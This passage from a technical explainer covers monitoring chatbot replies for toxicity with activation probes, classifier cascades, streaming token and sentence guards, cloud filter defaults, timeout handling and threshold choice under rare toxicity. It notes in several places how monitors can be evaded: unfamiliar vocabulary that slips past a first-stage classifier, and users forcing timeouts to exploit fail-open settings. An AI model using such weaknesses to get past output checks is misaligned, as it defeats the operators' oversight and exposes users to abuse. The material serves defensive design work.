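Here $x_{t,i}$ is activation $i$ at token $t$, and the weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples. This is the same weighted sum the SVM uses, with activations in place of word counts. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose one had only three, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and $b$ were zero. The sum $z$ would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Engineers call this raw number a logit, and the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it to a score between 0 and 1, here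 0.75.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computation two classifiers based on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, would need. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

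Only a company that runs the chatbot's model itself can use a probe, because a company that rents a model over the internet normally can't see its activations. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so the operator has to train a new probe for each new model.

The probe gives every token its own number, and the operator needs one score for the whole text. The simplest way is to take the average:

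$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t$$

The average token score works badly if only a small part of a text is toxic. Suppose each of ten abusive tokens scores 5 and every harmless token scores −1. In a 20-token reply, the average is 2, which suggests toxicity. In a 2,000-token reply with the same abuse, the average is −0.97, almost the same as the −1 for a reply with no abuse.

A moving average avoids this by giving most weight to the latest tokens:

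$$E_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each new value is halfway between the current token's number and the previous value. The highest value the moving average reaches anywhere in the text becomes the text's score. For five tokens, it might go like this:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's number | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Moving average | −0.5 | −0.75 | 1.63 | 2.81 | 0.91 |

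The text scores 2.81, and adding 2,000 harmless tokens after it wouldn't lower that score. If only the third token had been high, the text would have scored 1.63. With a threshold of 2, two suspicious tokens in a row would cause a flag, but a single one wouldn't. The moving average also takes little work to update, because software has to store only one number between tokens.

### Long texts

Taking the highest value creates a different problem, because a longer text gives the probe more chances to be wrong. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both problems on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes were designed to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not toxic replies. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 mainly short examples and tested them on very long prompts that combined a request with huge amounts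 of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |

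The plain average missed almost everything, and the moving average flagged more than one harmless prompt in eight. An attention probe tries to do better by learning which tokens matter. It computes two numbers from each token's activations, an importance $a_t$ and a value $v_t$, and takes a weighted average:

$$f = \frac{\sum_t e^{a_t} v_t}{\sum_t e^{a_t}}$$

This works well on short prompts, but in a long enough text the ordinary tokens still outweigh the harmful ones because there are so many more of them. Suppose a text has 900,000 ordinary tokens and 20 harmful ones, and each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The harmful tokens then have a combined weight of 20,000, which is only about 2% of the total weight in the average.

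Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design takes the highest token score, instead of an average, for each of several sets of learned weights and adds the results. It missed hardly any harmful prompts but flagged too many harmless ones, as one might expect when a single token can decide the result. The design they chose for further experiments takes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Text outside a window can't dilute that window's score, and one odd token has less influence than in MultiMax.

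The team also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. The best design missed 4.8% of harmful long prompts and flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Few chatbot replies approach 900,000 tokens, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a toxicity probe would perform. But averaging over a long text dilutes a short passage whatever the subject, and one insult in a 2,000-token story is enough to cause trouble. An operator should therefore test a probe on long replies with a short piece of abuse at the beginning, middle or end.

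Across all the tests, the chosen probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its weighted error rate, which penalised false flags on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini. The probe did worse when harmful intent emerged over several turns, missing 26% of those conversations while Gemini missed 14%. This weakness could also affect toxicity monitoring, since a remark may be demeaning only in light of what the user said earlier.

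### Unfamiliar data

Probes can do much worse than this. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but the best probe caught only 43% of harmful prompts from other collections. Larger models didn't help, and one probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 0.4%.

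To find out what the probes had learned, the team replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the team reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, most false flags disappeared. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The probes had largely learned typical phrasing and vocabulary, and a simple word-count classifier did almost as well on the familiar data.

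Other probes may not have this fault. Wang and colleagues trained each of their probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The two collections also differed in style, so a probe could do well by learning the style. Kramár and colleagues' training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Their chosen probe flagged 6.7% of new questions of that kind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%.

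A toxicity probe could go wrong in the same way. If its training data consisted of insults and ordinary helpful answers, it might learn to flag swearing, or sentences that begin with "You are". The harmless examples should therefore include translated abuse, villains' dialogue, counterspeech and friendly swearing. The operator should also hold back entire sources of examples for testing, because a random split of one collection would hide the problem.

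### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and a better one only where the cheap one is unsure. It needs two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, for the cheap classifier's score $s$:

$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} \text{no flag} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the second classifier decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

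With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, a reply that scores 0.05 passes, one that scores 0.97 gets flagged, and one that scores 0.6 goes to the second classifier. The thresholds don't have to be equally far from 0.5. An operator that worries most about false flags can set the upper threshold $\tau_2$ very close to 1, or remove it so that only the second classifier can flag replies.

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, they imagined sending every case to Gemini and then handing cases back to the probe in steps, starting with the highest and lowest scores. At each step they chose the cases that would add the fewest errors. Some steps reduced errors because the probe was right about cases that Gemini got wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either classifier alone.

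In one setting, the cascade sent 8% of cases to Gemini and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone. In a separate cost comparison, a cascade outperformed Gemini at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy. These figures come from test sets, although Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into its public Gemini products.

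Anthropic has tested a cascade on live traffic to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, from 2025, used separate language models to check prompts and replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that system raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

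In the new system, a linear probe reads the activations from all layers of the chatbot's model during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a guard model that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The guard model doesn't simply overrule the probe. The system combines their logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}$$

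If the probe gives 2 and the guard model gives −3, the weighted sum is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the guard model tended to disagree more than two guard models did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes, and weights near one half gave the best results.

Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored real conversations without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

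The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the cascade's precision. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs, their own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and an earlier cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. Most of the improvement over the 2025 figure therefore came from something other than the probe. The clear gain was in efficiency, since the final system used 3.5% of the older one's computing power.

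Most of the savings came from replacing the first stage of the earlier cascade. That stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage, and it sent on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage took 0.33 units and the second took 0.10, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute, and sending on 5.5% of traffic, reduces the total from 0.43 to 0.055 units, about an eighth as much.

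In general, if the first stage costs $c_1$, the second stage costs $c_2$ and a share $e$ of traffic reaches the second stage, the cascade costs

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

If a guard model costs 25% as much to run as the chatbot, checking every reply with it would add 25% to the computing bill. If a probe that costs almost nothing checks the replies first and sends on 5.5% of them, the guard model adds only 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.4%. Anthropic puts the overhead of its system at roughly 1% on traffic for Claude Opus 4, a larger model. The same guard model would add a bigger percentage to a small chatbot's costs.

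In the example service, 5.5% of traffic is 550,000 replies a day sent to the second stage. Only 10,000 replies a day are toxic, so at least 540,000 of the replies sent on would be harmless. That is acceptable because sending a reply to the second stage doesn't flag it, and the user may never notice. But if the service holds each reply until its check finishes, and the guard model takes 418 milliseconds, as WildGuard did, one reply in 18 waits that long. The average added delay would be only 23 milliseconds, but the p99 would be at least 418 milliseconds.

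The cost formula also works for toxicity, but a toxicity probe might have to send more than 5.5% of replies to the guard model. Few ordinary conversations resemble requests for weapons advice, whereas stories, jokes and quoted messages often contain abusive language. If the probe sent 20% of replies, the same guard model would add 5% to the chatbot's costs, still far below the 25% it would add by checking every reply.

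### DoorDash's two stages

DoorDash's system is for chat between people, but it deals directly with abusive language. Customers and couriers exchange over 4 million messages a day, and the company wants to check each one before delivering it. Sending them all to a language model would have been too slow and expensive.

DoorDash therefore trained a small classifier to recognise messages that are obviously safe, with a target of answering 90% of requests in under 100 milliseconds. If its score for "unsafe" is above 0.5, the message goes to a language model, which scores it for threats, profanity and sexual content. According to Pereira, fewer than 10% of messages go to the language model. The small classifier can't block anything by itself, and DoorDash's software chooses an action based on the language model's scores.

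Safety incidents linked to verbal abuse fell by about half after DoorDash introduced the system. Other changes at the company might explain some of the drop, but this before-and-after comparison is still useful because it measures what happened to people rather than accuracy on a test set. A chatbot operator would find the design harder to copy for live replies, because a streamed reply that stops for several seconds looks broken, while a message that arrives a few seconds late is hardly noticeable when the other person is driving.

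### What the first stage misses

The second classifier receives only the replies the first one sends on, so it can't catch toxic replies the first one misses. Suppose the example service's first stage sends on 90% of toxic replies and the guard model flags 95% of the toxic replies it receives. The cascade's recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Of the 10,000 toxic replies a day, the first stage misses 1,000, which even a perfect guard model couldn't catch, and the guard model misses another 450. The cascade flags the other 8,550.

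Cascades also assume that the first classifier has low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. This assumption failed when Majhi and colleagues gave their cascade 3,196 harmful prompts from sources that its word-count classifier had not been trained on. The classifier passed 2,307 of them (72%) with high confidence, so they never reached the language model in the next stage. Words missing from the training data had almost no weight, so a prompt full of them looked harmless. Tripling the width of the band between the two thresholds raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.57, but most of the harmful prompts still went undetected.

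Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this in their earlier cascade by setting the first threshold low enough to send on the vast majority of their known harmful examples. An operator could do the same with a collection of toxic replies, though the guard model would then have more replies to check. But this only protects against the kinds of abuse in the collection. If users start getting insults in new slang, or in a language that the first stage handles poorly, the first stage could score those insults too low to send them to the guard model.

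## Scoring a reply while it is being written

Most of the classifiers compared so far read finished text. When a chatbot streams its reply, the monitor has only the part already written.

Suppose a model writes 40 tokens a second, so a 160-token reply takes four seconds. If the operator holds the whole reply for one check, the user waits four seconds and then gets a full paragraph at once. If the operator shows the text as it arrives and checks it only at the end, the user has up to four seconds to read any abuse before it can be removed.

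Checking the reply in smaller pieces shortens the wait and the exposure to toxic text. But it takes more checks, and each check is based on less text.

### Whole replies, sentences and tokens

The table shows what each approach would involve if every reply in the example service had 160 tokens and every sentence had ten, the average sentence length in tests by Yu and colleagues. Their sentences are short because their software also splits text at commas.

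| | Whole reply | Each sentence | Each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per reply | 1 | 16 | 160 |
| Checks per day | 10 million | 160 million | 1.6 billion |
| Time to write each piece | 4 s | 0.25 s | 0.025 s |

A classifier that starts again from the beginning at every check also rereads a lot of text. For a 160-token reply, it would read 160 tokens with a single check at the end, 1,360 with 16 evenly spaced checks and 12,880 with a check after every token. Classifiers designed for streaming can avoid this by storing their earlier calculations, so they process each token only once.

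Unfinished text is also harder to judge. Suppose a user asks for a translation and the chatbot writes, "'People like you are vermin' is what the message says." The example service's policy allows this because the reply makes clear that the words come from the message. But a token-level classifier might stop the reply at "vermin", before the chatbot has identified the source. A check on the complete sentence would include that information. According to *FreoStream* (2026), token-level guards often block sensitive but harmless replies and become less reliable against jailbreaks because they lack this later text. An operator could avoid some mistakes by instructing the chatbot to name the speaker before quoting anything abusive.

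Li and colleagues measured how much worse an ordinary classifier performs on partial replies. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 to recognise harmful replies from the full text, and scored each by macro F1, the average of its F1 for harmful replies and its F1 for harmless ones. The models scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on complete replies, but between 0.79 and 0.89 when they classified each reply token by token. In the token-by-token test, the largest model still caught 98% of harmful replies but flagged 37% of harmless ones.

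### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues built their Streaming Content Monitor (2025) to judge unfinished replies. Training it required a label on every token, so the team first had a language model label each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as harmless. In "People like you are vermin", "people" and "vermin" would be labelled harmful, but "like" and "you" would not.

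These labels are crude, since "people" is not itself an insult. The team also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. Neither method gave reasonable labels.

The monitor learns to score individual tokens and whole replies at the same time. Both tasks use the same underlying model, so learning how replies turn out can help it interpret their beginnings. The training also penalises the monitor for calling a reply harmful without finding a harmful token in it:

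$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\ln\left(1 - c_{\text{reply}} + c_{\text{reply}}\,c_{\text{max}}\right)$$

Here $c_{\text{reply}}$ is the score for the whole reply and $c_{\text{max}}$ is the highest token score. If the reply scores 0.9 but the highest token score is only 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is also 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. In the middle-sized version of the monitor, leaving out this penalty reduced macro F1 from 0.98 to 0.93. After training, the team removes the part that scores whole replies, and only the token scorer runs on live text.

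The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged $k$ tokens as harmful, even if they are not consecutive. With $k = 3$, flagged tokens at positions 12, 40 and 41 would stop the reply at position 41. Raising $k$ increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count never resets, so a long harmless reply has more chances to reach the limit than a short one.

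With the best $k$ for each, the three sizes of the monitor had macro F1 scores between 0.956 and 0.979, about as good as classifiers that read the whole reply. On average, the monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens, and it stopped about half of them within the first 10%.

The test data was much easier than live traffic, however. About 44% of the replies in the dataset are harmful, compared with 0.1% in the example service. The largest version wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless replies. That rate is tolerable on the dataset, but in a service where toxic replies are rare, wrong stops would far outnumber correct ones. The harm was also easy to spot, because 46% of the sentences in a typical group of harmful replies were harmful. One insult in a long, helpful answer would give the monitor far fewer harmful tokens to count.

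Harmful replies in the dataset averaged about 416 words, so a monitor that stops a typical one 18% of the way through would do so after roughly 75 words. If the chatbot showed its text immediately, the user could read a short paragraph before the monitor stopped it.

### Finding the harmful point or predicting it

Qwen3Guard has a token-level version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is trained on labels that mark where a reply first becomes harmful. To find that point, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers cut off each harmful training reply after each token in turn and had several language models complete it. If the whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard flagged at least 85% of the completed replies, the token became a candidate for the point where the harm begins.

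Some models will continue almost any opening in a harmful way, so this test alone would mark some harmless openings as harmful. A large language model therefore also read only the text up to the candidate token and had to confirm that this text was already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests was labeled harmful, along with every token after it.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens look harmful. For example, it would not flag a reply if only tokens 12 and 40 looked harmful, but it would if token 41 did too. Because it reads token by token, its F1 score is on average about two points (out of 100) lower than that of the version that reads whole replies.

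StreamGuard, by Kavumba and colleagues, is designed to predict harm before it appears. Its training labels also come from continuations, but each label is the average harmfulness score of 16 continuations of a partial reply. If 12 of them score 1 and the other four score 0, the label is 0.75, even if the partial reply is still harmless.

The team's example is a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, but most continuations would. For toxicity, an equivalent might be "People like you are" in a reply that has already turned hostile. In a friendly reply, the same words could easily lead to a compliment.

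Kavumba and colleagues tested both guard models on 813 harmful replies in which annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. They counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of that sentence. They also measured false positive rates on harmless replies that resemble harmful ones.

| Guard model | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
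| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

At the largest size, StreamGuard caught more harmful replies without flagging more harmless ones. At the next size down, it caught more but also flagged more harmless ones, so some of its advantage may come from flagging more readily. In both cases, the standard for "on time" is lenient, because it includes a flag on the last word of an insult, when the user can already see the text.

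StreamGuard's predictions depend on which models wrote the continuations. It flagged 93.8% of the harmful replies on time when the continuations came only from a Llama model, and 85.9% when they came only from a Qwen model. An operator training a similar classifier could include continuations from its own chatbot, since other models might produce hostile text more or less often. Because the monitor acts on a prediction, it might also stop a reply over an insult that the chatbot was never going to write.

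Speed is less of a problem. The guard models in these tests took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the 9.8 milliseconds the small Llama model took to write a token. On similar hardware, an operator could check every token before showing it without falling behind the model.

### Reading the chatbot's hidden states

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba developed Kelp, which reads the chatbot's activations (also called hidden states) instead of its text. With 20 million parameters, it is larger than the linear probes described earlier but much smaller than a guard model. It added an average of 0.42 milliseconds per token. Generating 1,024 tokens took 23.1 seconds with Kelp and 22.7 without it.

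Kelp keeps a running memory of how risky the reply looks. The memory is a list of numbers, and each of them changes at every token in roughly this way:

$$s_t = (1-z_t)\,s_{t-1} + z_t\,\hat{s}_t$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the previous value, $\hat{s}_t$ is a new estimate based on the current token and part of the memory, and $z_t$ sets the weight of the new estimate. The formula resembles the moving average used by some probes, except that Kelp computes a new $z_t$ for each token, so it can change the memory a lot after a threat and barely at all after "the". A final layer turns the memory into a score for the reply so far.

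The team trained Kelp without labels on individual tokens. They treated the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless and gave the last ten the same label as the whole reply. For the tokens in between, the training discourages frequent changes and penalises scores that fall from harmful back to harmless. This saves a lot of labelling but could work badly for toxicity, because a reply that opens with "You idiot" would train Kelp to score those words as harmless. An operator would do better to label such openings separately.

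The test of Kelp used ten open models' answers to prompts from four safety datasets, with labels from a language model. On prompts from one of the datasets, WildGuard, Kelp had an F1 of 0.83 when a single harmful token was enough to flag a reply, compared with 0.77 for RoBERTa, a small encoder model. Kelp needed both its memory and its special training, as its F1 was 0.51 or lower with either one alone.

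Li, Wu and colleagues also substituted a refusal for every reply that Kelp flagged. The share of harmful replies fell from 16.5% to 2.0%, while the chatbot's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. Like other methods that read activations, Kelp has to be fitted to the particular chatbot. It performed almost as well when trained on replies from a closely related model, but noticeably worse when trained on replies from a model in a different family.

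### Holding back one sentence

SentGuard checks a reply one sentence at a time. The chatbot writes into a buffer that the user can't see. Each time the chatbot completes a sentence, SentGuard reads the user's message and the reply so far, while the chatbot starts on the next sentence. If the check finds nothing wrong, the software shows the checked sentence to the user. The user is therefore always about one sentence behind the chatbot and never sees a sentence that fails the check.

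Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard to judge partial replies using complete replies that they had cut short. For a harmful reply, they labelled some versions that ended before the first harmful sentence as safe, and versions that ended just after it as unsafe. On the WildGuardTest test set, SentGuard caught 89% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete replies.

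The table compares SentGuard with the other models the team tested. It gives averages over all five test sets and over the four that other researchers built. A harmless reply counts as flagged if it fails any check, so each extra check makes a false alarm more likely.

| Model | Caught within two sentences, all five sets | Caught, four outside sets | Harmless replies flagged, all five sets | Flagged, four outside sets |
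|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 90.7% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 80.1% | 84.7% | 22.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (whole reply) | 77.9% | 84.3% | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7% | 73.5% | 22.9% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 69.6% | 77.8% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 75.2% | 17.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 58.1% | 65.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 62.2% | 9.0% | 8.8% |

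SentGuard caught the most harmful replies early, whether or not the average included its developers' own test set. Without that test set, its lead over WildGuard shrank from ten percentage points to six, and Llama Guard 4 flagged slightly fewer harmless replies than SentGuard did. SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of harmless replies, but the rate varied widely, from 4.5% on one test set to 15.2% on another.

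The two-sentence measure is limited for toxicity because it counts from the start of the reply. A guard can do well only if the harm begins early or the opening shows that the chatbot is complying with a harmful request, as in "Sure, here's how to pick the lock." If an insult appears in the tenth sentence of a recipe with no earlier warning, a guard that catches it immediately still fails the two-sentence test. For toxicity, an operator should measure how soon the guard reacts after the abuse begins.

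The "sentences" are also often phrases, because the software splits text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, even in decimal numbers and abbreviations. Splitting this often keeps the wait short, but it can separate a quotation from the words that explain it. In "'People like you are vermin,' the message says," the first check would end at the comma after "vermin". An operator might accept a slightly longer wait and split only at the ends of real sentences.

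Stopping a harmful reply early also saves computing power, because the model generates 64 to 451 fewer tokens per reply on average, depending on the test set. The total saving is small when few replies are toxic. If the example service's replies averaged 160 tokens, even saving 451 tokens on each of its 10,000 toxic replies would cut its output by less than 0.3%.

### How long the user waits

In the earlier example from Yu and colleagues, pausing for each of 16 checks of 36 milliseconds added 576 milliseconds, and checking one chunk while the chatbot wrote the next cut this to 36. The saving depends on how fast the chatbot writes, because an overlapping check causes a delay only when it takes longer than writing the next chunk. At $v$ tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes $10{,}000/v$ milliseconds, so each of the first 15 checks adds

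$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\; 36 - \frac{10{,}000}{v}\right)$$

The last check always adds its full 36 milliseconds, because there is no further text to write. The total is therefore $15\Delta + 36$.

At 160 tokens a second, a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds, so the first 15 checks add nothing. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes only about 31 milliseconds and the checks begin to fall behind. Yu and colleagues give a total of 102.5 milliseconds for that speed. (The rounded figures here give about 107.)

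These totals measure how much later the reply finishes and leave out the wait for the first text. At 40 tokens a second, an unmonitored chatbot can show its first token after 25 milliseconds. With SentGuard, the user waits 250 milliseconds for the whole first chunk and 36 for its check, a total of 286. Both figures exclude the time the chatbot needs to read the prompt.

| Tokens per second | First text appears after | Delay at the end, overlapping | Delay at the end, pausing |
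|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 536 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| 40 | 286 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| 80 | 161 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| 160 | 99 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| 320 | 67 ms | 102.5 ms | 576 ms |

A slow chatbot therefore makes the first wait longer, even though it gives the checks more time. A long opening sentence also lengthens the wait. If the chatbot writes 40 tokens a second and its first sentence has 40 tokens and no commas, the user sees nothing for just over a second. The operator could shorten this wait by making the first chunk smaller, but the guard would then have less text to classify.

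The buffer can also absorb an occasional slow check. Suppose one check takes 400 milliseconds instead of 36 while the chatbot keeps writing at 40 tokens a second. The chunk being checked appears 364 milliseconds late, the next one 150 milliseconds late, and the one after that on time.

### What cloud services offer

Developers who use a cloud service usually choose between a few ready-made settings. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure offers the same two modes as Amazon's cloud service. The default mode holds each chunk of text until it has been checked, and the alternative, Asynchronous Filter, checks text in the background.

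If the asynchronous filter finds a violation, Azure guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 160 words) of the offending text. A 160-token reply is usually shorter than that, so the user could receive all of it before the signal. The developer's application then has to remove the text from the screen. Azure reports how many characters it has fully checked, so the application can tell which text is still unchecked.

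Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Some developers switch because the default feels slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit used to build chat applications, lists the asynchronous filter as a fix for replies that arrive slowly and in big chunks. The asynchronous filter still checks replies, but a developer who switches to it without adding a way to withdraw text leaves users exposed to anything it catches late. The page also suggests smoothing the display, which is safer if choppy text is the only complaint.

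AWS describes the default mode of its Amazon Bedrock service as the more accurate of the two. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters, or about eight words. Developers can choose a larger interval to run fewer checks on larger chunks of text.

Bedrock measures these chunks in characters, so a chunk can end in the middle of a word. In AWS's example, with an interval of three characters, the word "Agent" arrives in two pieces. An interval of 50 characters can also split an insult, so developers should test whether the filter still catches it.

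NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, has a different default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, once a developer turns on checks for streamed replies, the software sends each chunk to the user before checking it. The default chunk is 200 tokens, so a 160-token reply would reach the user in full before its only check. To hold text back until it is checked, the developer has to set "stream_first" to false. The developer would probably also want smaller chunks, because at 40 tokens a second, users would wait five seconds for the first 200-token chunk.

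NeMo Guardrails also carries over 50 tokens from one chunk to the next, so a check can detect an insult split across two chunks. This overlap helps less when the meaning depends on much earlier text. For example, "That's typical of you people" could look mild if the mention of the user's nationality came 300 tokens earlier.

These defaults matter because many developers never change them. For a public chatbot where toxicity is the main concern, holding short chunks is a sensible starting point. It delays the first text by a fraction of a second at ordinary writing speeds and keeps most detected abuse off the screen.

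### When a check times out

The operator sets a time limit for each check so that the service doesn't hold text indefinitely. If the check hasn't finished by then, the software can release the text unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed). Developers may not notice which their service does. Microsoft advises them to check Azure's filter results for errors, which suggests that a reply can reach the application even when the filter has failed.

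Suppose the example service runs one check per reply and 1% of checks time out, regardless of what the reply contains. That affects 100,000 replies a day, of which about 100 are toxic. Failing open would release those toxic replies unchecked, while failing closed would block them but also withhold about 99,900 harmless replies.

The case for failing open is stronger if the service checks every sentence. With 16 checks per reply, about 15% of replies would have at least one timeout, so stopping at the first timeout would cut off nearly 1.5 million replies a day. Failing open also does less damage if each check covers the whole reply so far, as with SentGuard. If the check on the fifth sentence times out, the check on the sixth covers both. The user might see one abusive sentence, but the monitor can still stop the rest.

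Failing closed makes more sense when a single missed reply could do great harm. A service that screens for weapons instructions might reasonably refuse to answer until its classifier recovers. An operator screening for toxicity might do the same in a service for young children. Failing closed is also safer if users can deliberately cause timeouts, for example by asking for extremely long replies, and then use the chatbot to write hateful posts.

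An outage needs its own plan, because every check fails at once. In an average hour, the example service sends about 417,000 replies, and 417 of them are toxic. Failing closed would shut down the chatbot for everyone. The service could instead switch to a cheaper backup classifier on its own servers, such as a small encoder model, and hold only the replies with the highest scores. The backup would make more mistakes than the main classifier but would catch some of the most obvious abuse.

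Whichever option the operator chooses, the software should record a timed-out check as missing, not as a score of zero. Otherwise, an hour of failed checks would look like an hour without toxicity. The software can then score the stored text once the classifier is working again, though this won't protect a user who has already read a toxic reply.

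## Setting the threshold when toxic replies are rare

All of these designs produce scores, so the operator has to choose the score at which the monitor flags a reply. Because toxic replies are rare in ordinary traffic, moving that threshold mostly changes how many harmless replies the monitor flags.

### From prevalence to precision

Suppose a service sends $N$ replies a day and a share $\pi$ of them are toxic. With recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the monitor makes $N\pi R$ correct flags and $N(1-\pi)F$ mistaken ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and $N$ cancels out:

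$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The example service has 10,000 toxic replies a day and 9,990,000 harmless ones. The table compares two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Toxic replies flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Toxic replies missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 99,900 | 4,995 |
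| All flags | 108,900 | 10,995 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 54.6% |

At the low threshold, the classifier correctly passes 99% of harmless replies, yet 11 of every 12 replies it flags are harmless. The classifier in the earlier table of 1,000 replies would do even worse here, with its precision falling from 68% to 3.8%.

The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{R}{F} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

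Harmless replies outnumber toxic ones by 999 to 1, so recall has to be 999 times the false positive rate for half of the flags to be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same bound to tools that predict violent crime. If 1% of people commit a violent offence, a tool's recall has to be at least 99 times its false positive rate for half of its warnings to be right.

A precision of 90% means nine correct flags for each mistaken one, so recall must be 9 × 999, or 8,991, times the false positive rate. At 60% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0067%, or one mistaken flag per 15,000 harmless replies. The monitor would then make 6,000 correct flags a day and 667 mistaken ones. To achieve this, the operator would need a better classifier or a second stage that removes most of the mistaken flags, because raising the threshold further would also lower recall.

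### Why benchmark results mislead

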